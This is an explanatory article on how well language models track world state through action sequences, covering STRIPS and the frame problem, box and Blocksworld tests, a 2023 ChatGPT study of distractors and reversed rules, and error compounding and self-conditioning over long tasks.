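# Robustness of language models' world-state tracking to distractors and reworded instructions

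## What it means to track the world through a series of actions

State tracking means keeping a description of the world correct as a series of actions changes that world. A cook does this when following a recipe, and a blindfolded chess player does it throughout a game. A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It has to track state whenever it answers questions about a story, writes a plan or carries out a long task. Linguists study much the same ability, which they call entity tracking.

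Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, divide state tracking into a model of the world, an understanding of how actions change it, and a memory of its current state. A fault in any of these can cause a wrong answer. Most tests therefore use toy worlds, where the actions are so simple that mistakes probably come from failing to keep track of the state.

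### A world of boxes and keys

Suppose a room contains two closed boxes, with a brass key in Box 1 and a silver key in Box 2. Someone opens Box 1 and takes the brass key, then carries Box 2, still closed, into the hall next door.

| Fact | At the start | After the first action | After the second action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box 1 is open | false | true | true |
| The brass key is in Box 1 | true | false | false |
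| The person holds the brass key | false | true | true |
| Box 2 is open | false | false | false |
| The silver key is in Box 2 | true | true | true |
| Box 2 is in the hall | false | false | true |
| The silver key is in the hall | false | false | true |

Each column is a *world state*, the full list of facts that hold at a given moment. An *action effect* is a fact that an action makes true or false, and the first action has three of them. A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before anyone can carry the action out: nobody can take the brass key from Box 1 unless it is there. *Persistence* is the rule that facts an action does not affect stay as they were, so Box 2 is still shut in the last column. The bottom row contains an *indirect effect*. Nobody mentioned the silver key, but it was in the box, and the contents of a box travel with it. (The brass key has gone into the hall too,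 in the person's hand, and a longer table would need a row for that.)

If we write a state as the set of facts that are true, with everything else false, one line covers the update:

new state = (old state − facts the action deletes) + facts the action adds

In symbols, S′ = (S \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided the preconditions of action a hold in S. The first action deletes "the brass key is in Box 1" and adds "Box 1 is open" and "the person holds the brass key". Facts in neither set carry over without a separate step. Applying the rule to ten actions in order gives the state after the tenth.

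Whoever designs the world must decide what happens when an action's precondition fails. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of deleting a file that does not exist. The designer can forbid the action, or allow it but have it change nothing. Both choices are reasonable, and a test has to make clear which one applies.

### The frame problem and STRIPS

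Early AI researchers found that formal logic does not supply persistence, however obvious it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with an object A that is red and in the house. One formula describes the effect of painting an object, and another describes the effect of moving it. If A is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the formulas imply that A is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its color.

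The obvious fix is to add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that takes almost M × N statements. Suppose a world has ten boxes, each holding one key, and ten actions, each of which opens a different box and takes its key. There are twenty facts to track: whether each box is open and whether someone has each key. Each action changes two facts and leaves eighteen unchanged, so the designer would have to write 180 statements about what stays the same. The frame problem is how to describe what actions do without also listing everything they do not do.

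Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, got around this problem by assuming that every relation an action did not name remained valid. STRIPS was a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It described each action by a name, preconditions and effects, with the effects divided into an add list and a delete list. To compute the next state, the program copied the current one, removed the facts on the delete list and added those on the add list. The update rule above uses the same convention.

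Indirect effects were harder to handle. If one box is at a certain spot and another is right beside that spot, the program can derive that the boxes are next to each other. When one of them moves, the derived fact must be removed too, although no delete list mentions it. Nilsson and Fikes therefore stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on, so that the program could check whether those still held. A later approach, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe, updates the basic facts first and then derives the rest from fixed laws. In their example, a light is on exactly when two switches are in the same position, so when one switch is flipped, the light's new state follows from that law.

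Logicians now regard the technical frame problem as largely solved. Philosophers took up the broader question of how any reasoner could tell which of its beliefs an action has put in doubt. For example, a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard also moves any spoon in the cup. Language models face something closer to this broader problem. When a model reads that someone carried Box 2 into the hall, the sentence doesn't come with an add list or delete list. The model has to infer the effects and leave the other facts unchanged. Leaving them unchanged is not trivial. In a 2023 test of ChatGPT, the growth in errors came mainly from facts that should not have changed.

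### The box task

The best-known test of this kind is in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). It uses seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, whose names come from a list of 100 everyday nouns such as "book" and "brain". A text describes the starting contents and then up to twelve operations. *Put* adds an object to a box, *remove* takes one out, and *move* shifts objects from one box to another. The model must then complete a sentence of the form "Box 1 contains".

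*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. Box 0 holds an apple, Box 1 a peach, Box 2 a clock and a jar, and the other four boxes one object each. The operations put a watch into Box 1, remove the jar from Box 2, and move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple. Under the update rule, *put* only adds a fact, *remove* only deletes one, and *move* does both.

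Kim and Schuster designed their test in response to an earlier one that models could too easily pass without tracking anything. Belinda Li and colleagues had given a language model descriptions of seven beakers of colored liquid and of liquid being poured and drained, then trained a small classifier to predict each beaker's state from the model's internal activity. The classifier was right about 75% of the time. But Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beaker states were the same as at the start, so always guessing "no change" would have been right that often. In many other cases, an instruction to drain the beaker was enough to determine the answer. On the 12.4% of cases that required tracking, the classifier was right 3.1% of the time.

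The box task therefore has no operation that empties a box, and its objects are placed in boxes at random, so a model cannot rely on knowing that eggs tend to end up in bowls. Researchers also split the results by how many operations affected the box the model is asked about. When that number is zero, the model can answer correctly by copying the opening description, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out.

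In 2023, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's initial contents, while the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 still got the full contents right in over a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster traced the difference to training on computer code, where writing a working program requires keeping track of its variables. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on naturalistic narratives and reports that the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that large enough models are more accurate than people.

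### Planning problems: PDDL and Blocksworld

In the box task, the model gets the actions and must work out the state, whereas in planning it gets a starting state and a goal and must find the actions. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues set out in *PDDL* (1998) for a planning competition. A domain file lists the kinds of objects, the relations between them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A task file lists the particular objects, the initial facts and the goal. PDDL keeps the STRIPS convention that facts not listed in an action's effects stay the same.

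Blocksworld is the standard example. Blocks stand on a table or on one another, and a single hand moves them one at a time. A block is *clear* when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of planning tests for language models, puts the rules in plain English, and they come down to four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
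| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X on table, X clear, hand empty | holding X |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |
| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |

A four-block problem from *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how planning depends on tracking. Block 3 is on block 1, which is on block 4, and block 2 is on the table by itself. The goal is to have block 2 on block 4 and block 3 on block 1. The second condition is already true, but block 4 is at the bottom of the pile, so the solver has to take the pile apart. The plan takes eight actions: it unstacks block 3 and puts it down, does the same with block 1,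 picks up block 2 and stacks it on block 4, then picks up block 3 and stacks it back on block 1. A solver that missed that the first action made "block 3 is on block 1" false would count the goal as met after six actions.

A program can check a plan by applying the actions one by one and rejecting the plan if a precondition fails or the final state does not meet the goal. The check does not show why a plan failed, since the model may have lost track of the blocks or may have searched badly. Success is more informative, because every step of a valid plan has to fit the state that the earlier steps produced.

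By that measure, models have improved a lot. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks across eight domains. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialized planning program solved 234. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. In Blocksworld, though, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a sound method that also makes the state easier to track.

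### Two ways of scoring an answer

When a model has to report a whole world state, it may get most of the facts right but not all, and there are two ways to score the answer. *Per-fact accuracy* is the share of individual facts reported correctly. *Whole-state accuracy* is the share of answers in which every fact is correct. An answer that gets three of four facts right scores 75% on per-fact accuracy and 0 on whole-state accuracy. Yang and Ettinger (2023) used both measures in the ChatGPT test in *Can You Follow Me?*, calling them State-EM and Step-EM respectively.

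The gap between per-fact and whole-state scores can be much wider than that. Yang and Ettinger's world has 20 facts (whether each of ten boxes is open and whether the agent has each of ten keys), and each step changes exactly two of them. A program that ignored the latest step and copied the true state from just before it would get 18 of the 20 facts right, a per-fact score of 90%, but would never get a whole state right. On the plain version of the test, ChatGPT's per-fact scores were between 92% and 96%, and its whole-state scores were between 19% and 52%.

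Per-fact accuracy and whole-state accuracy can differ widely even when errors are scattered. If each of the 20 facts had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 would be right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). At 99% per fact, the figure is about 82%. Whole-state accuracy is therefore the better measure of whether a model has tracked the world correctly, but it is harsh because it counts one error the same as twenty. The box task falls between the two, since an answer must name every object in the box and no others, but covers only one box at a time.

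How well copying the starting state works depends on the world and the question. Rezaee and colleagues placed three people in a line, had pairs of them swap places, and asked whether one person stood to the left or right of another. A baseline that ignored the swaps scored 48% after one swap, which is about chance.

### Context, chain of thought and thinking

A model's *context* is the text it can use to produce the next token: the instructions, the story so far, and anything the model has already written. *Answering directly* means giving the answer without writing intermediate steps. *Chain of thought* means writing those steps before the answer, usually because the model was prompted to. *Thinking* is similar text that a model writes before its answer because its developers trained it to.

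Written working of this kind matters a great deal for state tracking. A transformer, the standard design of language model, has no separate memory that it can revise as it reads, but it can write "Box 1 now holds the peach and the watch" and refer back to that sentence later. In Rezaee and colleagues' test with a line of three people, Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, was right 82% of the time after one swap and 52% after ten when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it was right 84% of the time after ten swaps. GPT-3.5, however, was close to guessing after two swaps even with chain of thought, while GPT-4o scored at least 90% at every number of swaps tested, with or without it.

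A state-tracking score therefore means little without knowing whether the model could write out its reasoning before answering, and how much it could write. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all 65,536 tokens it was allowed while thinking about a single planning problem.

### What counts as robust

A model is *robust* to a change in its input if its answer stays the same whenever the correct answer stays the same. One test is to add a *distractor*, which is material irrelevant to the answer. Yang and Ettinger put a stray sentence after an action, such as a remark that it is a nice day. A distractor can also be a *no-effect step*, an action that changes nothing relevant to the question, such as removing the jar from Box 2 when the question is about Box 1. Another test is *rewording* an instruction without changing its meaning, such as replacing "remove the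 car from Box 1" with "take the car out of Box 1". Kim and Schuster argue that tracking should be largely independent of such wording, because choosing "take out" over "remove" does not change what the boxes contain.

A model can be robust without being accurate. If it answered "closed" to every question about every box, it would be perfectly robust but useless. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and treat stable accuracy as proof of robustness. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right both before and after a rewording, but ten correct answers become wrong and ten wrong ones become correct. Its average accuracy stays the same, even though a fifth of its answers changed when none should have.

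*Rule reversal* tests something different from a change of wording. The instructions change what the answer format means, against ordinary usage, so that "True" stands for a box that nobody has opened. The boxes and keys behave as before, but the correct output is now the opposite of what it was. Rule reversal therefore measures whether a model can keep to an unusual convention as well as whether it can track the boxes, and a low score does not show which of the two failed. A model could track all ten boxes and all ten keys correctly, forget the reversal when it wrote its answer, and get all 20 facts wrong.

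## A controlled test of distractors and reversed rules: ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, Yang and Ettinger tested whether ChatGPT, then the leading chatbot, could keep track of a small world of boxes and keys, and whether it did so by following the instructions or by relying on familiar words. Newer models do much better on comparable tasks, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful because it tests distractors, unfamiliar names and reversed rules in the same world, which lets readers compare their effects.

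### The test

In the prompt, the model plays an agent that must find its way out of a quest. Ten boxes each hold a key, and one of the keys opens a door, though the agent never tries to open it. At each step, the agent opens one box and takes one key. The model must then list all 20 facts in a form like OPENED(BOX-3)=True or OBTAINED(KEY-2)=False.

Each condition had 50 cases. The prompt began with two, three or five worked examples, in which the correct list followed each step. More steps came after these without lists, and the model had to give the list after the last one. The number of these unaided steps was random, from one to eight after two examples, one to seven after three, and one to five after five. Prompts with more examples therefore had fewer unaided steps on average (4.5 after two examples and three after five). This alone could explain part of the higher scores with five examples.

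No step in this world undoes an earlier one. An open box stays open, and the agent keeps every key. The correct list therefore marks everything that some step has mentioned as "true" and the rest as "false", regardless of the order of the steps. Yang and Ettinger acknowledge that a simple program with a table could solve every case. They count this in the test's favor, because it means the failures can't be explained by the difficulty of the puzzle. But the test doesn't cover facts that change back, as when an object is put in a box and later taken out.

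### Random names, reversed rules and stray sentences

Yang and Ettinger replaced the names with random strings so that ChatGPT couldn't do well by copying words from a step into the answer. For example, "Box 2 is open" might become NvSWxzvJb(jqC-2)=True. The strings were new in every case, and the instructions explained them. The steps kept their English verbs, as in "Open jqC-3 and retrieve bsS-2". Researchers also use this technique, called *symbol obfuscation*, in planning tests.

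They also reversed the rules in two ways. One version swaps the truth values, so that False stands for an open box and True for a closed one. The other puts a capitalized "Not" into the definition, so that OPENED(BOX-3)=True means the box "has Not been opened". The printed example of this second version mistakenly defines False as "has not been opened" too, which leaves no way to describe an open box. This mistake may appear only in the paper. If ChatGPT received the same text, it had to work out the convention from the worked examples, and the contradictory instruction partly explains its low scores. Without the mistake, both versions would state the same rule in different words.

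Yang and Ettinger picked the stray sentences for the distractor test at random from the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of American English texts.

### The scores

Each cell gives whole-state accuracy first and per-fact accuracy second, in percent. There was no distractor test with three examples.

| Condition | Names | Two examples | Three examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
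| Ordinary | plain | 22 / 92 | 34 / 93 | 36 / 95 |
| Ordinary | random | 19 / 92 | 22 / 93 | 52 / 96 |
| Stray sentence | plain | 18 / 91 | – | 44 / 96 |
| Stray sentence | random | 34 / 93 | – | 50 / 96 |
| Reversed with "Not" | plain | 10 / 77 | 6 / 75 | 0 / 84 |
| Reversed with "Not" | random | 13 / 89 | 20 / 90 | 12 / 90 |
| Truth values swapped | plain | 6 / 72 | 2 / 69 | 2 / 79 |
| Truth values swapped | random | 19 / 85 | 14 / 87 | 12 / 89 |

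With plain names and five examples, ChatGPT gave a perfect list in 36% of ordinary cases, in 44% of cases with a stray sentence, and in none of the cases reversed with "Not". The 36% is the score to expect if ChatGPT got each fact right 95% of the time and its errors were independent.

With only fifty cases per condition, the scores are imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 6.8 percentage points for a score of 36% and 7.0 for 44%. If the two sets of cases are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(6.8² + 7.0²), or about 9.8 points, which is more than the eight-point gain with stray sentences. The largest difference in the four distractor comparisons, from 19% to 34% with random names and two examples, is 1.7 standard errors, and it is also a gain, whereas a distractor would be expected to lower the score.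 So there is no sign that stray sentences hurt ChatGPT, although a test of this size could easily have missed a drop of ten points.

The largest effects of rule reversal are much too big to be sampling noise. With plain names and five examples, the number of perfect lists fell from 18 out of 50 (36%) to none. The true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but even then the drop would be 30 points. The faulty wording of the "Not" version cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT scored 2% on the swapped version, which Yang and Ettinger worded consistently. The results with random names are less clear. Reversal cut the score from 52% to 12% with five examples, but none of the drops with two or three examples exceeds sampling noise.

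Three of the whole-state scores don't fit a test of 50 cases, which can only give even percentages. The scores are 19% twice and 13% once, all with random names and two examples. Perhaps the researchers dropped some unusable answers, since nine correct lists out of 47 would round to 19%. The response data could settle this, but Yang and Ettinger's project page still listed the data as "under preparation" when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the page in 2024.

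### Why random names sometimes helped

Yang and Ettinger expected random names to make the task harder, but ChatGPT sometimes did better with them. They suggest that unfamiliar strings may have reduced the influence of unhelpful associations learned in training, so that the model relied more on the prompt. They did not test this directly, though they ran another experiment that randomized only some of the names.

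When they kept OPENED and OBTAINED but gave the boxes and keys random names, ChatGPT produced a perfect list 74% of the time with five examples. This was the best score in the study, about four standard errors above the 36% for plain names. When they kept BOX and KEY but replaced OPENED and OBTAINED, the score was 30%. They describe the results for partly random names as very similar to those for fully random ones, but the two partly random versions differ by 44 percentage points. The benefit seems to have come from renaming the objects, though the study doesn't explain why.

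The words OPENED and OBTAINED mattered more under reversed rules. ChatGPT got more facts right when random strings replaced them, in both versions of the reversal and with any number of examples. With two examples and swapped truth values, for instance, it got 85% of the facts right with the strings and about 72% with the English words. The boxes were no easier to follow with the strings, so the difference probably comes from the wording. OPENED(BOX-3)=True looks like a statement that the box is open even when the instructions define it differently, whereas a random string has no ordinary meaning that could conflict with the instructions.

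Under reversed rules, the errors also clustered in certain lists. With fully random names, two examples and swapped truth values, ChatGPT got 85% of individual facts right and 19% of lists perfect. If the errors had been independent, about 4% of lists would have been perfect. Under the ordinary rule with the same names, the predicted and actual figures are both 19%. ChatGPT apparently applied the reversed rule completely in some cases and failed to follow it consistently in others.

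ChatGPT got 79% and 84% of the facts right under the two rule reversals, but these scores are less impressive than they look. A program that copied the last worked list and ignored every later step would average 70% with five examples.

### Starting from a later state

ChatGPT's accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. When Yang and Ettinger asked for the full list after every step, whole-state accuracy with two examples dropped from 60% to 40% by the third step. With five examples, it was still 60% at the sixth step.

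The number of steps might not be the cause, since the state changes too. Every box starts closed, but later the list mixes open and closed boxes, which could be harder to report. To separate the two explanations, Yang and Ettinger skipped some early steps (at most three, according to the notes with their code) and gave the model the state those steps would have produced. If mixed lists were the problem, ChatGPT should have done no better with fewer steps.

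ChatGPT did much better in three of the four comparisons. With two examples, whole-state accuracy rose from 22% to 46% with plain names and from 19% to 48% with random names. With five examples, it rose from 36% to 60% with plain names but only from 52% to 54% with random names. The three large gains are each at least 2.5 standard errors. They suggest that ChatGPT struggled mainly with working through steps without help, and that reporting a mixed list was comparatively easy.

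### Three kinds of change between answers

The lists that ChatGPT gave after each step also made it possible to see which facts went wrong. Suppose an early step opened Box 2 and the sixth step opens Box 7. Box 2 should stay open, but the model's answers about it might change in several ways:

| Answer about Box 2 after step 5 | After step 6 | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| closed (wrong) | closed (wrong) | retained error |
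| open (right) | closed (wrong) | hallucinated update |
| closed (wrong) | open (right) | accidentally correct answer |

Yang and Ettinger report that retained errors and hallucinated updates both rose quickly as the number of steps grew. Accidentally correct answers also rose, especially under reversed rules, so some of the facts scored as correct were luck. Correct updates became rarer, but the number of facts that ChatGPT rightly left alone fell much more steeply, so its main trouble was preserving facts that should not have changed. This is partly because each step changes two facts and leaves 18 alone, so most errors would involve unchanged facts even if the model were equally bad at updating and preserving them.

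### Did ChatGPT forget?

Yang and Ettinger conclude that ChatGPT has "non-persistent in-context memory". Their experiment does not show that the model stores a list of facts and gradually loses entries from it, though the phrase suggests this.

All the steps stayed in the prompt, so ChatGPT could read them again each time it answered. As Yang and Ettinger describe the procedure, later prompts did not include the model's earlier lists. So if Box 2 was open in one answer and closed in the next, the model had worked out the list twice and got different results. Chance also played a part, because the researchers used OpenAI's default settings, under which the model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. Because the earlier lists were not in the prompt, a retained error may be the same misreading made twice. It is not evidence of *self-conditioning*, the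 tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT often failed to work out the current state from the text it was given, and failed more often when it had to combine more steps. Rezaee and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT in 2023. It answered at least 95% of questions correctly before anything had changed, so its sharp decline after one or two changes did not come from misunderstanding the tasks. They attribute the decline to a lack of usable memory, by which they mean the context, where a model can write notes. Yang and Ettinger's answer format allowed only a list of 20 truth values, with no place for notes.

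In Rezaee and colleagues' tests, the stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote longer answers when there were more changes to follow, whether or not the prompt asked for its reasoning. The correlation between answer length and number of changes was 0.91 when the prompt asked for reasoning and 0.85 when it didn't. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.03. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores with up to ten changes were therefore partly due to reasoning it wrote out without being asked.

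Models can also get the right answer without keeping a running state. Most of the models that Rezaee and colleagues tested did better when people in a line moved by a stated number of places than when they swapped positions. Their written reasoning showed that they did better because they added up all of one person's moves and ignored the order of events. The same shortcut works for boxes that never close again, since the model only has to check whether any step opened Box 2. An error would then come from a failed search rather than from forgetting. It is impossible to tell from scores alone which explanation is right, and in 2026 Tang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet examined how models beyond toy size handle state changes internally.

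### How far the results reach

Yang and Ettinger took their findings as a warning about AI systems whose rules of conduct are written in the prompt, but the evidence comes mostly from one model in one toy world. In a small comparison, text-davinci-003, a close relative of ChatGPT, got between 88% and 96% of facts right with two examples, about the same as ChatGPT. Vicuna-13B, an open model, got at most 32% right, even with five examples. That is worse than guessing, because many of its lists were incomplete or unreadable. Yang and Ettinger also note that better prompts might have brought out more of ChatGPT's ability.

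The distractors were also easy. A random sentence from a newspaper or novel has nothing in common with a step that opens a box, so a model can ignore it without knowing anything about the state. The test did not include steps that have no effect, such as someone shaking a closed box and putting it back. Newer tests include these steps, which a model can dismiss only if it understands what they do.

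*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, reprints the study's tables and adds no new models. Yang writes in the abstract that "state-of-the-art models" struggle to follow a changing environment "despite massive context windows", but this claim rests on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could take in only about 4,000 tokens. In the introduction, Yang presents the result as a case of "Lost-in-the-Middle", the tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. The tables cannot support that label because the study never compared how well ChatGPT handled early, middle and late steps.

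## Long action sequences and a model's own earlier errors

ChatGPT's trouble with longer sequences was typical of language models at the time. Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, gave seven models a starting state and a list of actions, and asked them to describe the resulting state. The problems came from five planning domains, including Blocksworld. On average, GPT-4 got the state right 69% of the time and Llama 3 70B got it right 39% of the time. Success fell by an average of 80% between one action and seven. Llama 3 did as well as GPT-4 with a single action and fell behind only on longer sequences.

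Hirsch and colleagues also read 30 of the models' mistakes and found two common kinds. Sometimes a model put an object in two places at once, such as a ball that was both in the robot's grip and in room 2. In terms of the update rule, it had added the new fact without deleting the old one. At other times a model ignored an action, for example by still describing a door as locked after the robot had unlocked it.

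Rezaee and colleagues posted their benchmark in late 2025, but it covers models from 2024 and earlier. Besides the people who swap places in a line, it has two other tasks. In one, three people swap the objects in their hands, and in the other, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. These are the accuracies after ten updates, in percent:

| Task | Llama 3 70B, direct | Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought |
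| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places in a line | 52 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Objects in hands | 24 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Lights | 68 | 98 | 100 | 98 |

The lights task is easier because each switch sets a light to a fixed position, so only the last press that affects a room matters. In the swapping tasks, the result of each swap depends on the swaps before it. Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, like GPT-3.5, soon scored close to chance on both swapping tasks.

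A model can fail on a long sequence for at least three reasons. Even a small, constant error rate compounds over many steps. The growing text may make each step harder. The model's earlier mistakes may also make new ones more likely, which is called self-conditioning. All three lower the score in much the same way, so researchers need experiments that separate them.

### How a constant error rate compounds

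Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It then gets H steps in a row right with probability p^H. To find the length of task that it completes with success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it is about 693. The number of steps is much smaller if the task has to succeed more often than half the time:

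| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 95% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For example, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps.

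The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration and don't expect it to describe real models. Independence is sometimes a fair approximation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats certain carrying errors in long addition as flips of a biased coin, and for some models this matches the pattern of mistakes.

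A model's error rate per step may rise as the sequence gets longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbors. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. At this rising rate, the model's chance of success falls to 50% at 22 steps, compared with 34 steps at a constant 2%. Across the twelve models, the 50% point ranged from 19 to 31 steps. Some of the rise may come from planning rather than tracking, because the models also had to find the moves, which is harder in longer puzzles. The reasoning models ran only at medium effort.

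The formula can also mislead when applied to an average over many models. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures with every step written out. Average accuracy fell from 63% for five steps to 20% for 95. A score of 63% after five steps corresponds to about 91% accuracy per step, and at that rate models would get only about 0.02% of the 95-step procedures right. The actual score was far higher, probably in large part because strong models keep the average up on long procedures, where weak models have already failed.

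In models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. But 28% of 95 steps is about 27 correct steps, so the models got further in absolute terms. They rarely recovered from a wrong answer. When Panda and colleagues accepted any answer in a response instead of only the first, accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points.

According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often than ordinary models on LogiQA2, a logic test.

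### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first three words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64), the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7.

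Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs, without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of them, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn. At 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of leveling off, although there were at most four sizes in each family. The work was presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2026.

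Models did either the lookup or the addition alone almost perfectly over long runs when they had no total to maintain. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The amount of work per step matters too, since the same Qwen3 models can keep a written counter that goes up by one each time (*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 2026).

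### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Old mistakes did not count again, so the decline had to come from new ones.

This distinction matters because one wrong number can make every result computed from it wrong. Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, give the example of a 64-step task in which each step adds two earlier results and the model can see only some of them. The model made 19 errors at steps where a number it needed was missing and 26 by adding numbers that were already wrong. None came from faulty addition. Scoring only the final answers would make these errors look like poor arithmetic.

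To find out where the new mistakes came from, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the chat history with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer is correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 is due to the length of the context. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises is self-conditioning.

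They found both effects, but larger models resisted only one of them better. With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size, and three very large models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. Yet all three got worse as the number of planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to continue text in the most likely way. A model may treat a series of wrong sums as a pattern to continue, much as it picks up a pattern from worked examples in a prompt.

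Self-conditioning cannot explain a model's first mistake, because until then there are no mistakes in its history. The share of Qwen3-32B's runs with no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns, and this drop must come from the risk of a first mistake accumulating over turns, perhaps at a rate that rises as the context grows. Self-conditioning affects what happens after the first mistake, including whether the run ends up with many. It therefore does the most damage in tasks where a single error would be harmless or easy to repair.

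*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) measured how often 18 models dropped a wrong answer while answering series of questions about videos. The models dropped a wrong answer in the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Harder questions also lead to longer runs of wrong answers, so repetition may account for only part of the difference.

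### How thinking changes the result

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Prompting for chain of thought did not give Gemma 3 the same protection.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons why the models were immune to their own earlier errors. Training with rewards for correct results may make a model less inclined to continue whatever pattern it sees. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because the set-up removed their thinking from previous turns. When the researchers read the models' thinking, they found no references to earlier answers. If the second explanation is right, the result may not carry over to tasks where a model has to build on its earlier work.

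Hiding old turns helped non-thinking models. Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer when it was given only its most recent turns. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the next step needs from earlier turns. For problems that depend on older details, *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes training a model to summarize its work as it goes, so that it always continues from a short context.

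Asking models to check their earlier answers was less useful. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checking used up its context sooner. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

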